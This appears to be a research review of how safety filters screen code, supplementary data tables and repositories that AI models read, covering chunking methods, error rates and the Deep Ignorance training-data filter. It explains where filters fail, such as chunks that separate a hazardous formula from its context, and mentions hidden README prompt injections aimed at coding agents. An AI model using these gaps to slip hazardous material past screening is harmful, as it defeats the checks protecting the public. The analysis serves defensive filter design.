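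In Anthropic's Log4Shell example, the score on this axis falls to zero only because every scanner now detects the flaw. By the same logic, a model that repeats a public file adds nothing, whatever the file contains.

The sceptic can also point to the security community's long-held view, which Anthropic cites, that defenders gain more than attackers when someone finds a flaw and discloses it responsibly. If that view is right, a filter that stops defenders' AI tools from reading vulnerability reports does more harm than good. The laboratory trial also gives the sceptic some support, because adding a model to ordinary internet access barely changed the main outcome.

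### What a person still has to do with a public file

This argument is weak because someone who could have fetched the file may not have been able to use it. To use a public dataset, someone has to know that it exists, recognise it among the search results, understand its columns and adapt the values to their own equipment. A model can help with all of this. It can also combine files that are of little use separately, such as a data table and the article that explains its columns. Using the files together then takes less skill, even if each has been public for years.

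The Log4Shell example does not refute this point, because the scanner everyone has today is a finished tool. The equivalent for the weather station would be a free program that corrects the readings by itself. A public folder with a script and an unlabelled table is much less than that, since its user still has to work out that `d` is the correction for each sensor. The counterfactual argument is therefore strong when the person in question can already use the public material, and weaker when they can only obtain it.

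Anthropic explains that attackers can sometimes build an exploit from a public vulnerability report or security patch, and it blocks its models from generating exploits automatically for that reason. It treats the model's work on these inputs as a hazard even though they are public.

The two sides also differ on whose gain matters. Anthropic's axis gives most weight to help that is useful to experts "and not only novices". That is reasonable for a scale meant to identify the most dangerous jailbreaks, but a model could score low while enabling many more people to carry out attacks that experts could already manage. That low score would be acceptable to someone mainly worried about the most capable attackers, but not to someone worried about the number of attackers.

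For plain explanations, the sceptic seems to be mostly right, since a reader who can find a clear article can usually follow it. The reply to the sceptic is stronger for exploit code, because the models in Saebo and colleagues' experiment produced attacks more often with working PoCs than without them. But the experiment had no human comparison. Given the same PoC and no model, a professional exploit developer might have done as well, and a beginner might have failed entirely. For laboratory data, the evidence is too thin to favour either side.

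### Experiments that would decide it

To settle the question, researchers would need to vary the model and the files separately. They could give three groups of novices a harmless version of the task, such as correcting the weather station's readings. Group A would have only a browser. Groups B and C would also have a model, but group B's search tool would withhold scripts and tables, while group C's model could read everything. The model's total uplift is group C's success rate minus group A's, and the part that screening removes is group C's rate minus group B's.

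If A, B and C succeed 10%, 15% and 40% of the time, screening removes 25 of the 30 points of uplift, and the sceptic is wrong. If the rates are 10%, 38% and 40%, the uplift is still 30 points but screening removes only 2, presumably because people in group B open the withheld files themselves and follow the model's general advice. If all three rates are about equal, the model adds nothing, so there is nothing to screen for. Hong and colleagues compared the equivalents of A and C, so their trial could not have distinguished the first two cases even if it had found a large effect.

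Such a trial would have to be large. If 6.6% of the browser-only group succeed, as in the laboratory trial, an 80% chance of detecting a doubling would require about 250 people per group (using a one-sided test at the 5% level). Three groups would need roughly five times as many people as Hong and colleagues recruited. Counting completed steps instead of finished projects would reduce the number of people needed, and software tasks would be cheaper to run than laboratory ones. Including both beginners and professionals would show whether the model mainly helps people who lack skill, as the reply to the sceptic assumes.

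Measuring what files add to a model is easier because it needs no human participants. Researchers could repeat the open-book test with the same fact written as a sentence, stored in a table and embedded in a script, and compare a model's accuracy on the three versions. They could also make the model search for the file, since the open-book test, the Wikipedia test and the PoC experiment all supplied the right material directly.

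## How source code is split up, and what a filter then sees

The third premise is that filters trained on prose misjudge code and data. Even a filter trained entirely on code would still sometimes misjudge it, because a filter often receives only a piece of a program, and that piece may not show what the program does. The chunking method determines where each piece begins and ends.

### Four ways to cut a program

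The simplest method, the fixed window, splits code into chunks of a set number of lines, characters or tokens (the short units of text that a model processes), usually repeating a few lines so that neighbouring chunks overlap. Wu, Jahangirova and colleagues (2026) note in *How Does Chunking Affect Retrieval-Augmented Code Completion?* that this method needs no parser and works in any language, but can cut a function in half or join unrelated code. Jarmak gives the example of a 100-line window that ends just after a function's signature, the line that gives its name and inputs, and leaves the body for the next chunk. Repeating twenty lines can keep a short definition whole, but long functions are still split, and the index fills up with duplicates.

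Function chunking makes each function one chunk and splits it between statements only if it is too long. It discards code outside functions, where programmers often put settings and constants. Declaration chunking keeps each class's name, data fields and function signatures but drops the function bodies. Wu and colleagues' version also leaves out functions marked as private.

The fourth method is syntax-tree chunking. A parser reads the program and builds an abstract syntax tree, a nested outline in which a file contains classes and functions, and these contain statements. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *CAST*, use the tree to choose the cuts:

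1. Parse the file. If all of it fits within the size limit, keep it as one chunk and stop.
2. Otherwise, go through the top-level units in order and add each to the current chunk while the total stays within the limit.
3. When the next unit would exceed the limit, close the current chunk. If that unit fits on its own, start a new chunk with it.
4. If the unit is too large even on its own, open it up and apply steps 2 and 3 to its parts, then carry on with the next unit.

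The limit counts characters other than spaces and line breaks, because two passages with the same number of lines can contain very different amounts of code.

Suppose the limit is 1,000 characters and the weather-station script has imports (120), settings (300), a function that reads a sensor (500) and a class that processes readings (1,700). The first three total 920 and make up chunk 1. The class is too large, so the procedure splits it into a heading (150) and three methods, or functions that belong to the class (650, 300 and 600). The heading and first method form chunk 2 (800), and the other two methods form chunk 3 (900). Each method is still whole, but chunk 3 no longer includes the name of its class. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this lack of context from higher levels of the tree as a limitation. Their library, *ASTChunk* on PyPI, has an option to add a header to each chunk with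 details such as the file path.

### Which chunks help a model write code

Zhang and colleagues compared cAST with fixed-size chunks of lines. On RepoEval, a benchmark of code completion in Python repositories, cAST raised Recall@5, the share of needed items that appear in the first five results, by 4.3 points (from 70.7 to 75.0) with one of the three search models in their main comparison. The other two gained 1.8 and 2.4 points. On 300 tasks from SWE-bench, which asks models to fix problems reported on GitHub, the headline gain in Pass@1, the share of tasks solved at the first attempt, was 2.67 points, or eight more tasks. The full SWE-bench results cover ten pairings of search model and language model. cAST did better in seven and worse in three, so the improvement is not dependable.

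Wu and colleagues ran a larger controlled comparison, crossing the four chunking methods with four search models, five code-writing models and nine combinations of chunk size and context length. Not every code-writing model ran on both benchmarks, so there were 864 settings. They scored each setting by the percentage of completions that exactly matched the original code, and ran the Java test separately to check the Python results. The table gives the average score over all settings for each benchmark.

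| Chunking method | RepoEval, calls to other code | RepoEval, single lines | CrossCodeEval, Python | CrossCodeEval, Java |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No retrieval | 34.13 | 43.80 | 9.14 | not given |
| Function | 42.27 | 51.27 | 24.21 | 22.31 |
| Declaration | 45.85 | 54.84 | 27.71 | 26.94 |
| cAST | 45.93 | 56.54 | 28.19 | 27.62 |
| Fixed window with overlap | 46.23 | 56.91 | 28.40 | 26.51 |

Function chunking was worst everywhere, by 3.57 to 5.64 points on RepoEval. The other three methods scored close together, and the ranking was the same for every search model and every code-writing model on RepoEval. Wu and colleagues suggest that function chunks do badly because most functions are shorter than the size limit, which wastes space, and because the method discards code outside functions. The amount of retrieved text mattered about as much as the method. Increasing it from 2,048 to 8,192 tokens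 added 0.7 to 4.2 points, depending on the method. Overlap made almost no difference with larger chunks. The code-writing models all had only 6 to 9 billion parameters, so larger ones might behave differently.

Both studies measured usefulness, not hazard screening, and the most useful chunks may not be the easiest to screen. Declaration chunks scored within about two points of the best method on the Python benchmarks even though they leave out the function bodies. If the weather script were dangerous, declaration chunks would contain the names of its functions without the formula, and function chunks would contain the formula without the constants at the top of the file. Fixed windows would contain everything but cut it in arbitrary places. The gains from longer context also give developers a reason to retrieve more code, which leaves more for a filter to check.

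### Nine pieces of one program

Suppose the script has grown to 414 lines of about 10 tokens each, or 4,140 tokens. Many small classifiers accept at most 512 tokens at a time, so a filter might cut the file into 512-token windows without overlap. The first eight windows cover 4,096 tokens, and the ninth holds the last 44, about four lines. The table describes five of the nine windows.

| Chunk | Lines | Contents | What a reader of this chunk alone could tell |
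|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–51 | Opening comment, imports, list of sensor corrections | What the program is for, but not how it applies the corrections |
| 2 | 52–102 | Code that reads bytes from a cable | The program communicates with some device |
| 4 | 154–204 | The end of one function, then a formula using `rh`, `t` and `d` | One number adjusts another |
| 7 | 308–358 | Code that draws charts | Someone wants to plot columns of numbers |
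| 9 | 410–414 | The lines that start the program | Almost nothing |

The first chunk states the program's purpose, and the fourth contains its most important part, the formula. If the subject were dangerous, a filter that relied on subject matter might flag chunk 1 but pass chunk 4. Removing only chunk 1 would leave the formula available to the model. A filter might also make the opposite error and flag chunk 2, because code that reads raw bytes from a device resembles something intrusive, although anyone who had read the opening comment would know that the device is a humidity sensor.

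Experiments on question answering show a similar loss. *ChunkRank* (2026) compared answers from whole documents with answers from 256-token pieces. Chunking did worse on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several facts, and the paper attributes this to the separation of facts that belong together. That test deliberately split short documents, so it exaggerates the effect. Combining the results afterwards may not help. *An Empirical Study of VLM Pipelines for Long-Document QA* (2026) had a model answer a question on each part of a long document and then merge the answers. Merging could not recover evidence that no single part had revealed. A filter that adds up nine scores has the same problem if the hazard lies in the relation between chunks 1 and 4.

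Chunking can also mislabel the examples given to a classifier. *Large Language Models for Biomedical Article Classification* (2026) split example abstracts into pieces of up to 800 characters and gave each piece the label of the whole abstract. This is reasonable for an abstract, which usually keeps to one subject, but the same method would label the chart-drawing code in a dangerous 414-line program as dangerous too.

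### How errors add up over a file

Suppose that the filter wrongly flags 1% of harmless chunks, and that the system blocks a file if the filter flags any of its chunks. If the errors are independent, the chance that all nine chunks of a harmless file pass is 0.99⁹, or about 91.4%. The filter therefore wrongly blocks about 8.6% of harmless nine-chunk files. In general, a false-alarm rate of *p* per chunk over *n* independent chunks gives

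1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

A repository with twenty such files has 180 chunks, and the chance of at least one false alarm among them would be about 84%. To keep false alarms to 1% of nine-chunk files, the filter would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.11% per chunk. It is therefore hard to tell from published per-passage error rates how often a filter would block whole programs.

The same rule improves recall when the hazard is visible in several chunks. If three chunks are each recognisably dangerous and the filter catches each with 60% probability, it misses all three only 6.4% of the time. But if no chunk looks dangerous alone, the filter flags each at about its false-alarm rate, so it catches about 8.6% of the dangerous files, no more than the share of harmless files it wrongly blocks.

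Chunks of a real program are not independent. They share an author, a programming language, variable names and a subject, so whatever confuses the filter in one chunk probably recurs in the next. Overlapping windows also contain some of the same lines. If the filter flagged either all nine chunks or none, the false-alarm rate per file would be 1%, the same as per chunk. The rate per file would be highest, at 9%, if no file had more than one false alarm, so the 8.6% estimate is close to the worst case.

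Correlation also concentrates the errors on certain files. Suppose 2% of harmless programs are security tools, and the filter flags half of their chunks and none in any other program. The average error rate is still 1% per chunk, and the system blocks only about 2% of harmless files. But these include almost every security tool, so the errors fall on the defenders who most need their assistants to read such code. Developers can tell which pattern they have only by measuring errors on complete files, grouped by type.

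### Flagging any chunk or scoring the whole file

*Gate AI* (2026) describes a security filter that uses the any-chunk rule. The filter gives a long input the highest score of any of its chunks and flags the input if that score reaches a single fixed threshold. In the published test, every input fitted into one chunk, so the results don't show how well the rule works.

A filter that averages chunk scores makes different mistakes from one that flags a document when any chunk crosses the threshold. *Large Language Models for Biomedical Article Classification* averaged the scores and told the model that it was reading a fragment. Suppose the threshold is 0.5, and one chunk of a program scores 0.9 while the other eight score 0.05 each. The any-chunk rule flags the program, but averaging lets it through because the average is only 0.14. Averaging therefore suits a document with one subject throughout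 much better than a long program with a short dangerous function.

In a second program, all nine chunks score 0.3. Both rules pass it, yet someone who read the complete file might recognise at once that the pieces make up an attack. Of the three methods, only scoring the whole file could catch this, because only it can connect the opening comment, the formula and the formula's constants. It also makes one decision per file, so false alarms do not build up as files get longer.

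Whole-file scoring can fail too, because a small hazard can disappear in a large file. *Lost in a Single Vector* (2026) tested a similar problem in search, where the task was to find one relevant passage in a long text. At 4,000 tokens, a single embedding for the whole text worked as well as separate embeddings for its chunks. At 32,000 tokens, the single embedding's hit rate fell to 0.08, while chunks of 512 and 1,024 tokens both stayed above 0.64. The nine-chunk program is close to 4,000 tokens long. A language model that reads the whole file does not have to compress it into one embedding, but Rafiei Oskooei and colleagues note that models also become less accurate as irrelevant text accumulates in their context.

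For files of a few thousand tokens, scoring the whole file seems the better default, while the any-chunk rule is more useful for very long files. Developers can combine the two by checking chunks first and sending any suspicious file for a full reading. This removes many false alarms, but it cannot catch the second program, because its chunks all look harmless. Attaching the file path and opening comment to every chunk before scoring takes less compute, and PyPI's library can do much the same for search.

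### READMEs, comments and files that resist parsing

A repository's README often states a purpose that individual chunks of code don't, but the README may be false. He, Kapravelos and colleagues (2024), in *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub*, describe a repository whose README suggested a blockchain application but whose code stole cryptocurrency from anyone who ran it. The repository had 111 stars, GitHub's mark of popularity, and they suspect at least 109 were fake. A filter should therefore read the README together with the code and not assume the README describes the code accurately.

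READMEs can also contain text that visitors do not see. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (2026) scanned the READMEs of the two million most-starred GitHub repositories and found 360,225 hidden regions. After review, 107 repositories had hidden text aimed at AI tools, and four of those cases were attacks. The study looked for attempts to manipulate agents, not hazardous detail, but hidden text also matters for screening because a filter that checks only the page visitors see may miss text that an agent would get from the raw file.

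Parsers often treat a comment as a separate unit from the function below it, so splitting code by its syntax tree can put the two in different chunks. Jarmak warns that losing a comment may mean losing a constraint that the code does not express. A filter screening the function's chunk also loses its best clue to the function's purpose.

A Jupyter notebook, the most common kind of notebook, stores code, explanation and results in one structured text file, so a filter that splits the raw file would get formatting marks and long encoded images among the code. Extracting the cells first solves most of this, but the filter then has to classify several kinds of content in one document. Jarmak suggests mixed chunking policies for repositories with notebooks, templates and generated code.

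The parser cannot handle some files at all. PyPI's description of the cAST library lists only Python, Java, C# and TypeScript. It omits C, which programmers use for much low-level software, although other tools based on the same parser family support many more languages. Even a file in a supported language may fail to parse if it is incomplete or uses newer syntax. Jarmak recommends falling back on fixed windows and recording the failure, because a system that silently drops such files leaves a gap that later looks like a search error. The gap matters more for screening, because a file missing from the index has also missed any check made during indexing, but an agent with direct access to the repository can still open it.

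Compiled programs contain machine instructions with little readable text. *GitHub Engagement Signals for CVE Prioritization* (2026) notes that some repositories related to known vulnerabilities contain compiled or deliberately obscured code. A text filter can detect little in a compiled file, and a model that only retrieves the file can learn little from it. But an agent with the right tools can translate the instructions back into readable code, so the filter needs to check the translated code.

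### How coding agents read repositories now

Rombaut (2026), in *Inside the Scaffold*, examined the source code of 13 open coding agents. Eight of them, including OpenAI's Codex CLI and Google's Gemini CLI, give the model general search commands such as `grep` and `find` and let it decide where to look. Only one, Moatless Tools, lets the model call an embedding search. The others use structures prepared by software, such as a map of which files depend on which. Rombaut excluded Anthropic's Claude Code because its source code is not public, but *LARGER* (2026) describes Claude Code, Codex and OpenCode as all reaching code through a small set of command-line tools. According to Rafiei Oskooei and colleagues, prepared indexes are used mainly by editor-based assistants such as Cursor.

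Agents may keep using plain text search even when they have an alternative. In a 20-task pilot for *How Much Static Structure Do Code Agents Need?*, agents had a tool that showed which functions call which, but mostly used `grep`. The distinction between plain search and search by meaning may also become less important, since *Small Agents with Semantic Search* (2026) tested agents that could search by meaning from the same command line.

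An agent can read much more or much less than a chunk. When it opens a whole file, the model gets the complete program, including the link between the opening comment and the formula. A filter that screens the same text in 512-token windows has less context than the model it protects. *Agentic Repository Mining* (2026) instead shows an agent passing file contents through `grep` and `head`, which prints only the first lines, to read just the few lines it needs. The result may contain a dozen lines with no indication of what surrounds them.

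The order of reading also varies between runs. *CodeGrep* (2026) compares two attempts at one task in Django, a web framework. The first agent searched repeatedly for `oauth2`, an outside product mentioned in the bug report, opened files of little relevance and failed after 74 actions. The second had hints from a separate search model, went straight to `related.py` and solved the task in 15 actions. If half of the first agent's 74 actions returned text and a filter had a 1% false-alarm rate on each result, the chance of at least one false alarm would be about 31%, again assuming independence. The same filter would interrupt the second agent less often, though both agents were doing the same harmless task.

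A developer could check each result as it arrives, but a series of short extracts can add up to a complete program without any one of them looking dangerous. Checking everything the agent has read so far avoids this, but takes more compute as the conversation grows. Another option is to check the complete file the first time an agent reads any line of it. This gives the filter the context that an extract lacks, and each file needs checking only once unless it changes. However, the system may block a harmless extract because of something elsewhere in the file that the agent would never have read.

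## How tables and supplementary files are read

A chunk of a spreadsheet may contain only numbers, while a chunk of a script usually includes a few names or comments that hint at its purpose. The text that explains the numbers is often in another file, and how much of it a filter receives depends on how the system finds, opens and converts the table.

### From a paper's supplement to the context

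Suppose a user asks an assistant which light setting produced the heaviest plants in a study of lettuce grown under lamps, and the measurements are in a supplementary Excel workbook. The model first has to find the workbook. PubMed, the main search engine for biomedical abstracts, and PubMed Central (PMC), an archive of free full-text articles, do not index the content of supplementary files (Wei, Leaman and colleagues, 2025, *FAIR-SMART expands access to supplementary materials for research transparency*). Google can index Excel files and CSV files (plain text with commas between the values), so an ordinary web search might find the workbook directly. Otherwise the model has to find the article and follow a link from it.

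A program has to decode a downloaded Excel workbook before a filter can check its text. Anthropic's hosted fetch tool doesn't accept the format, so an agent with a command line has to open the file or a user has to upload it. Some supplements arrive in compressed archives, which made up 6% of the supplementary files that Wei and colleagues counted in PMC's open-access collection. A filter that checks only the download can't read the files inside an archive, because they haven't been unpacked yet.

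A workbook can also have several sheets, with the legend on a separate one. Pandas, a Python library that many scripts use to load tables, opens only the first sheet unless the programmer specifies otherwise, so a script could load the legend without the measurements, or the reverse. Researchers who lay out sheets for human readers may also not follow any of OpenAI's advice on preparing spreadsheets for ChatGPT, which is to use descriptive column names in the first row, put one record on each row, and avoid putting unrelated tables on one sheet.

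Large tables then have to be shortened. According to OpenAI's *File inputs*, the company's programming interface reads at most the first 1,000 rows of each sheet and adds header information and a model-written summary. If the lettuce workbook has 5,000 rows, the model gets a fifth of them, and so does a filter that checks the same text. For detailed analysis, OpenAI recommends a hosted command line instead, where the model can run a program over all 5,000 rows. That program might print only the best row, so a check on tool results would have only one line of numbers to judge.

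Indexed search cuts the table into chunks instead. Some commercial products split each sheet separately, cut only between rows and repeat the header at the top of every chunk. With plain fixed windows, only the first chunk has the header. In Wei and colleagues' random sample of 10,000 articles, the main texts contained 25,103 tables averaging just under 1,000 bytes, and the supplements contained 12,268 averaging about 284,000 bytes. At four bytes per token, which is high for digits, the average supplementary table is about 71,000 tokens long and fills about 140 windows of 512 tokens. A few very large files probably inflate that average, but a table a tenth as long would still have its header in only one window out of 14.

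### Tables in articles and CSV files in repositories

A table in the article itself is much easier to screen than one in a supplementary file. It is short enough to fit in one chunk, its caption is directly above or below it, and the surrounding paragraphs discuss it. On a web page, HTML tags also mark every row and column.

PDFs are worse, because they store the position of each character on the page and often have no record of where a row or column begins. Wei and colleagues convert PDF tables into plain running text for this reason. OpenAI's interface sends a model with vision both the extracted text and an image of each page. The model can then match each number to its heading, while a filter that reads only the extracted text gets a string of numbers with no column breaks. The filter has to check the images too to judge what the model sees.

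CSV files in repositories have no sheets, merged cells or captions. The column names, if there are any, are usually on the first line, and any explanation is in the README or in the script that loads the file. An agent that runs `head` on the lettuce data would get the column names and a few rows. If it used `grep` to search for `250`, it would get the matching rows without the column names. An agent may never open the README, but a model that has already read it can interpret the rows without help.

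### One row in three forms

Suppose that the lettuce workbook contains this row:

`L3, 250, 16, 21, 1.84`

Its header is:

`tray, PPFD, h, d, DW`

The caption is in the article and reads, "Dry weight (DW, in grams) of lettuce seedlings after *d* days under lamps. PPFD is the light intensity in micromoles per square metre per second, and *h* is the hours of light per day."

Suppose also that a developer wants to catch data on plant growth, as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. The developer's filter flags any text containing at least two terms from a list that includes "lettuce", "seedlings", "dry weight" and "PPFD". O'Brien and colleagues used the same two-term cut-off for their training data. The table shows what each kind of reader could conclude. These are predictions based on how the methods work, not experimental results.

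| Text | Human reader | Word list | Trained classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare row | A label and four numbers on an unknown subject | No terms, so it passes | Has no basis for a judgement beyond its usual response to strings of numbers |
| Row with header | A plant scientist recognises PPFD and guesses that DW is dry weight; most other people can't | One term, so it passes | May recognise plant research if its training included the abbreviation |
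| Row with header and caption | Anyone can tell which light setting produced which weight | Four terms, so it flags the text | Should recognise the subject easily |

The numbers are identical in all three forms, so a filter that flags only the captioned version is reacting to the caption, which appears in the article but not in the workbook.

Seeing more rows would help a human reader work out what the columns mean. A column that contains only 12, 16 or 20 is probably hours of light, and one whose values rise steadily with it might well be growth. A classifier could learn to make the same inferences, but it would need many examples of real tables.

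The missing caption also limits how useful the file is. Without it, 1.84 could be grams or milligrams, and a grower who guessed wrong would be off by a factor of a thousand. If both the filter and the model have only the bare row, the filter's lack of context does little harm, because the model can't interpret the row well either. The danger is greatest when the model has information the filter lacks, either because it read the article two steps earlier or because it can interpret a term like PPFD when a small classifier can't. A check on the whole conversation would cover both documents, provided the article is still in the context. Attaching the article's title and the table's caption to the workbook before screening takes less computation, and is similar to how a code filter can attach a file path to each chunk.

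*Ten simple rules for making the supplement increase your paper’s impact* advises researchers to define acronyms and variables inside supplementary files so that machines can interpret them without the main text. Following this advice would make dangerous tables easier to recognise, but also easier to use.

### Whether the format matters

Developers can serialise the same table in several ways. CSV puts commas between values, Markdown draws columns with vertical bars, HTML wraps each cell in tags, and a common JSON layout repeats the column name beside every value. With that JSON layout, a filter would never receive a row without its column names, but the repetition makes the text longer. *Toward Real-World Table Agents* (2025), a survey, notes that HTML and LaTeX (a typesetting language) may preserve more of a table's structure but need more tokens, and that a model's maximum context length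 makes large tables difficult in any text format.

Experiments suggest that the choice of table format usually changes accuracy by only a few points. *LTEM* (2026) tested six formats on questions about tables. Averaged over five models, exact-match accuracy was 81.2% with HTML, 80.8% with CSV and 77.7% with LaTeX, and some models did particularly badly with LaTeX. The tables averaged 392 tokens in HTML and 149 in CSV, so a filter with a 512-token window could fit three average-sized tables in CSV but only one in HTML.

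Other recent comparisons do not favour one format as clearly. In *TeleTables* (2026), which uses tables from the telecommunications industry, one model answered 85.6% of questions correctly with HTML and 83.6% with either JSON or Markdown, although Markdown used 42% fewer tokens than HTML. *OfficeQA Pro* (2026) compared HTML with a form of Markdown in 11 agents that searched a large set of documents. Seven did better with HTML, by modest margins, but two Claude models did substantially better with Markdown. The paper suggests that the differences reflect the formats in each model's training data. The effect of format also depends on the type of question. *TABQAWORLD* (2026) found that JSON helped models look up values but made them worse at calculations that run across several rows in order.

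Compact formats can damage complicated headers. Suppose the lettuce table has a "Dry weight" heading that spans two columns, "day 7" and "day 21". According to *A Table Is Worth 64 Tokens* (2026), HTML can represent this structure without loss, while Markdown flattens it. Even so, in the paper's tests on two question-answering benchmarks, Markdown's accuracy ranged from 0.7 points below HTML's to 4.7 points above it.

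If formatting lowers a general-purpose model's score by only a few points, a filter built on a similar model should also be able to read a serialised table, and the table's syntax is unlikely to be the main difficulty. These experiments don't show whether a filter would understand the table's subject, because they all gave the model a question that pointed to the answer, and none measured how a missing header or caption affects a safety judgement.

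### How much of the supplementary record is within reach

Supplementary files are common, but estimates vary. Wei and colleagues found at least one in 40% of PMC articles published in 2023. Gobeill, Caucheteur and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the potential of PubMed Central supplementary data files*, put the share at around 80% for the 2020s. Images probably account for much of the difference, because JPG pictures alone make up almost half of the supplementary files in Gobeill and colleagues' count, while images, audio and video together make up only 8% in Wei and colleagues' count.

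Software can extract text from nearly all files that contain text. Wei and colleagues converted 99.46% of 5.1 million PDF, Word, Excel, PowerPoint and plain-text files into a standard format. Gobeill and colleagues succeeded with 99.7% of modern Excel files but only 93.8% of CSV files, some of which had formatting errors or an unusual character encoding. CSV is the simpler format, so its higher failure rate is a little surprising.

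Extracting a table's text doesn't always preserve its structure. When Wei and colleagues checked the files of 100 articles by hand, 65% of the tables still had their rows and columns, and all the others came from PDFs. Wei and colleagues also estimate that PDF tables make up only about 2% of all supplementary tabular data, presumably by volume, since most of the volume is in spreadsheets. Gobeill and colleagues describe an extreme case, a 465-page PDF containing one table whose wider columns continue on non-consecutive pages, and judged its structure impossible to reconstruct.

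Search is improving as well. Gobeill and colleagues spent two years extracting text from PMC's supplementary files and released it as BiTeM's *Supplementary Data Index*, which anyone can search. About 24.5 million of its 35 million documents are figures from the articles themselves. FAIR-SMART, built by Wei and colleagues, lets programs request articles by the type of data in their supplements. The team examined the top ten results from each search engine for 14 topics. Of the 140 results from each, 129 from FAIR-SMART were articles with relevant data, compared with 114 from PubMed and 96 from PMC's own search. PubMed did well even though it doesn't search the files, presumably because abstracts often indicate what kind of data a paper has.

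An abstract is much less help to someone looking for a specific value. Gobeill and colleagues searched for the names of major biological databases and for accession numbers, the codes that identify individual database entries. Including the supplements increased the number of articles that mentioned a database by only 6%, but 97% of all the accession numbers were in supplementary files alone. This supports part of the second premise, since the precise identifiers are in the data and missing from the prose, but it does not show that the hazardous details are there too. Nearly 60% of supplementary table data by size is about the activity of genes and proteins, and a filter would presumably have no reason to stop most of it.

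Scientific text corpora used to train and test language software may include far fewer tables and supplementary files. *S2ORC* (2019) describes the Semantic Scholar Open Research Corpus, which contains text extracted from 8.1 million PDFs and from the LaTeX source of 1.5 million papers. It mentions the original text of tables only for the LaTeX papers, and *SciXGen* (2021) found that almost half of the table data and image links were missing even for those papers. The corpus has since grown to 15.7 million papers, according to *Large-scale dataset of automatically classified rhetorical sections in scientific papers* (2026), which lists citations, section headings and text positions among the features that the conversion marks. None of the three papers mentions supplementary files in describing the corpus. Training data drawn from it for a classifier would probably include many sentences about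 tables but few complete tables. Corpora built from PMC articles may keep more tables, because PMC distributes its articles in a structured format that preserves those in the main text.

*CGBench* (2025), a test of how well models reason about clinical genetics, omits supplementary files because ordinary prompting handles tables and figures poorly. Yet it cites estimates that much of the evidence on genetic variants is in those files.

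### Whether models can find and use the right table

*LABBench2* (Laurent, Bou and colleagues, 2026), a biology benchmark, tests whether models can both find and read the table that answers a question. It includes 125 questions, written by biologists, that can be answered only from a paper's supplementary files. The leading models of late 2025 did better on these with access to web search and code, but still much worse than on questions about main texts. Laurent and colleagues suspect that this is largely because supplementary files come in so many types.

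They also asked questions about main-text tables in three versions. The model received an image of the table, the whole paper as a PDF, or only the question, in which case it had to find the paper itself. Performance was highest with the image, lower with the PDF, and lowest with only the question. Models were very good at reading a table when given an image of it, and much of the difficulty was in finding it.

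Better tools seem to remove much of that difficulty. *BioMedArena* (2026) tested six Gemini and Claude models on the same benchmark with and without its own research toolkit. On questions that required supplementary files, databases or tables, the toolkit raised average accuracy from 10–25% to 50–65%. The gain on questions that required supplementary files was 38 percentage points. Accuracy on questions about the text of papers, patents and clinical trials started at 75% or more and rose by less than 10 points. Poor access to supplements has therefore provided some accidental protection against models using dangerous tables, and that protection is shrinking. The questions were about ordinary biology, so the gains are little evidence of whether a model would agree to answer a dangerous one.

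### A search for hazard classifiers that read tables

If supplementary tables are becoming easier for models to reach, it matters whether any filter was built to judge them. A single search of the preprint server arXiv for hazard classifiers trained or tested on tables or spreadsheets, limited to papers since June 2024, returned eight papers on guard models, which are language models trained to label text as safe or unsafe under a written policy. None of the eight appears to describe training or testing on tables. A suitable classifier may well exist, since this was only one search and it did not cover the biomedical literature, the open web or classifiers that companies keep private.

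Most of the guard models the query found were built for chat. *ExpGuard* (2026), a paper on moderation in specialised fields, describes earlier models such as WildGuard that judge users' requests and the answers to them. *GLiGuard* (2026) trained its model on WildGuard's training set and tested how well it classifies prompts on five collections. *Shieldstral* (2026) is more flexible because it takes a safety question in ordinary language with a text or image and returns a score. A developer could ask it whether a spreadsheet, or a picture of one, contains dangerous measurements. But its published results are for text and image safety benchmarks, and its accuracy on a column of numbers is unknown.

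The closest existing tool sorts tables by subject. Wei and colleagues had ChatGPT name the type of each table in a sample, then merged more than 5,000 resulting types into 40 categories, such as gene expression, patient characteristics and dose-response data. They assigned every other supplementary table to the category of the most similar table in the sample. These categories are too broad to separate dangerous datasets from harmless ones in the same field, and the team has not yet checked them against human labels on a large scale. But they could help a developer choose which tables to examine more closely, and the method has already processed millions of files. To train a hazard classifier on the selected tables, the developer would still need labelled examples, some with captions and some without.

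## Why filters trained on prose misjudge code and tables

A classifier learns to judge tables only if its training examples include labelled tables, and few developers describe their training examples in enough detail for others to check. O'Brien and colleagues give this detail for the filter used in *Deep Ignorance*. That filter screened training data, not search results, but a developer could run the same kind of check on a fetched document.

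### How the *Deep Ignorance* filter decides

The team wanted to remove "proxy" knowledge, meaning biology that is harmless itself but close enough to dangerous biology to stand in for it in an experiment. Their examples came from WMDP, a public benchmark whose compilers had collected 24,453 papers on proxy subjects and 66,360 on general biology. The filter works in four steps:

1. Llama 3.3 70B, a language model from Meta, reads proxy papers, extracts scientific terms that are unlikely to appear in general text, and then checks that each term is relevant to biological risk.
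2. The team keeps a term only if proxy papers account for at least 40% of its occurrences. The final list has 6,178 terms.
3. A document that contains two or more listed terms goes on to a classifier. Any other document passes.
4. The classifier, a fine-tuned version of a small model called ModernBERT-Large, estimates the probability that the document is proxy material. It reads at most 8,192 tokens at a time, so the system cuts longer documents into chunks and removes the document if any chunk scores above the threshold.

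According to the paper's main text, the terms came from all 24,453 papers, but its appendix gives 15,231, the number set aside for training. The appendix figure is more plausible, because taking terms from the test papers would have made the test too easy.

Most documents never reached the classifier. The word list alone cleared 91.58% of the roughly 410 million web documents in the main training set. In the team's main experiments, the classifier was used only for a short final training stage, which contained more science, and the word list cleared 90.64% of documents there too. A data table with fewer than two listed terms would therefore pass without being classified, however well the classifier handled tables.

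### What the classifier learned from

The classifier's 198,184 training documents came from three sources.

| Source | Proxy | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Documents with the benchmark's own labels, mostly papers | 15,231 | 59,041 |
| Papers that a language model rewrote as articles, lectures or exams | 45,801 | 18,575 |
| Web documents that Llama 3.3 70B labelled | 6,485 | 53,051 |
| Total | 67,517 | 130,667 |

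About 90% of the proxy examples were papers or rewritten papers. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that a classifier trained on papers may struggle with other kinds of document, so they added the rewritten versions and web pages. None of the three sources consists of code or data tables, although some web pages may include a little of either. The harmless examples also include WMDP's documents on offensive cybersecurity. That is reasonable for a biology filter, but it means the classifier has learned to classify text about hacking as harmless.

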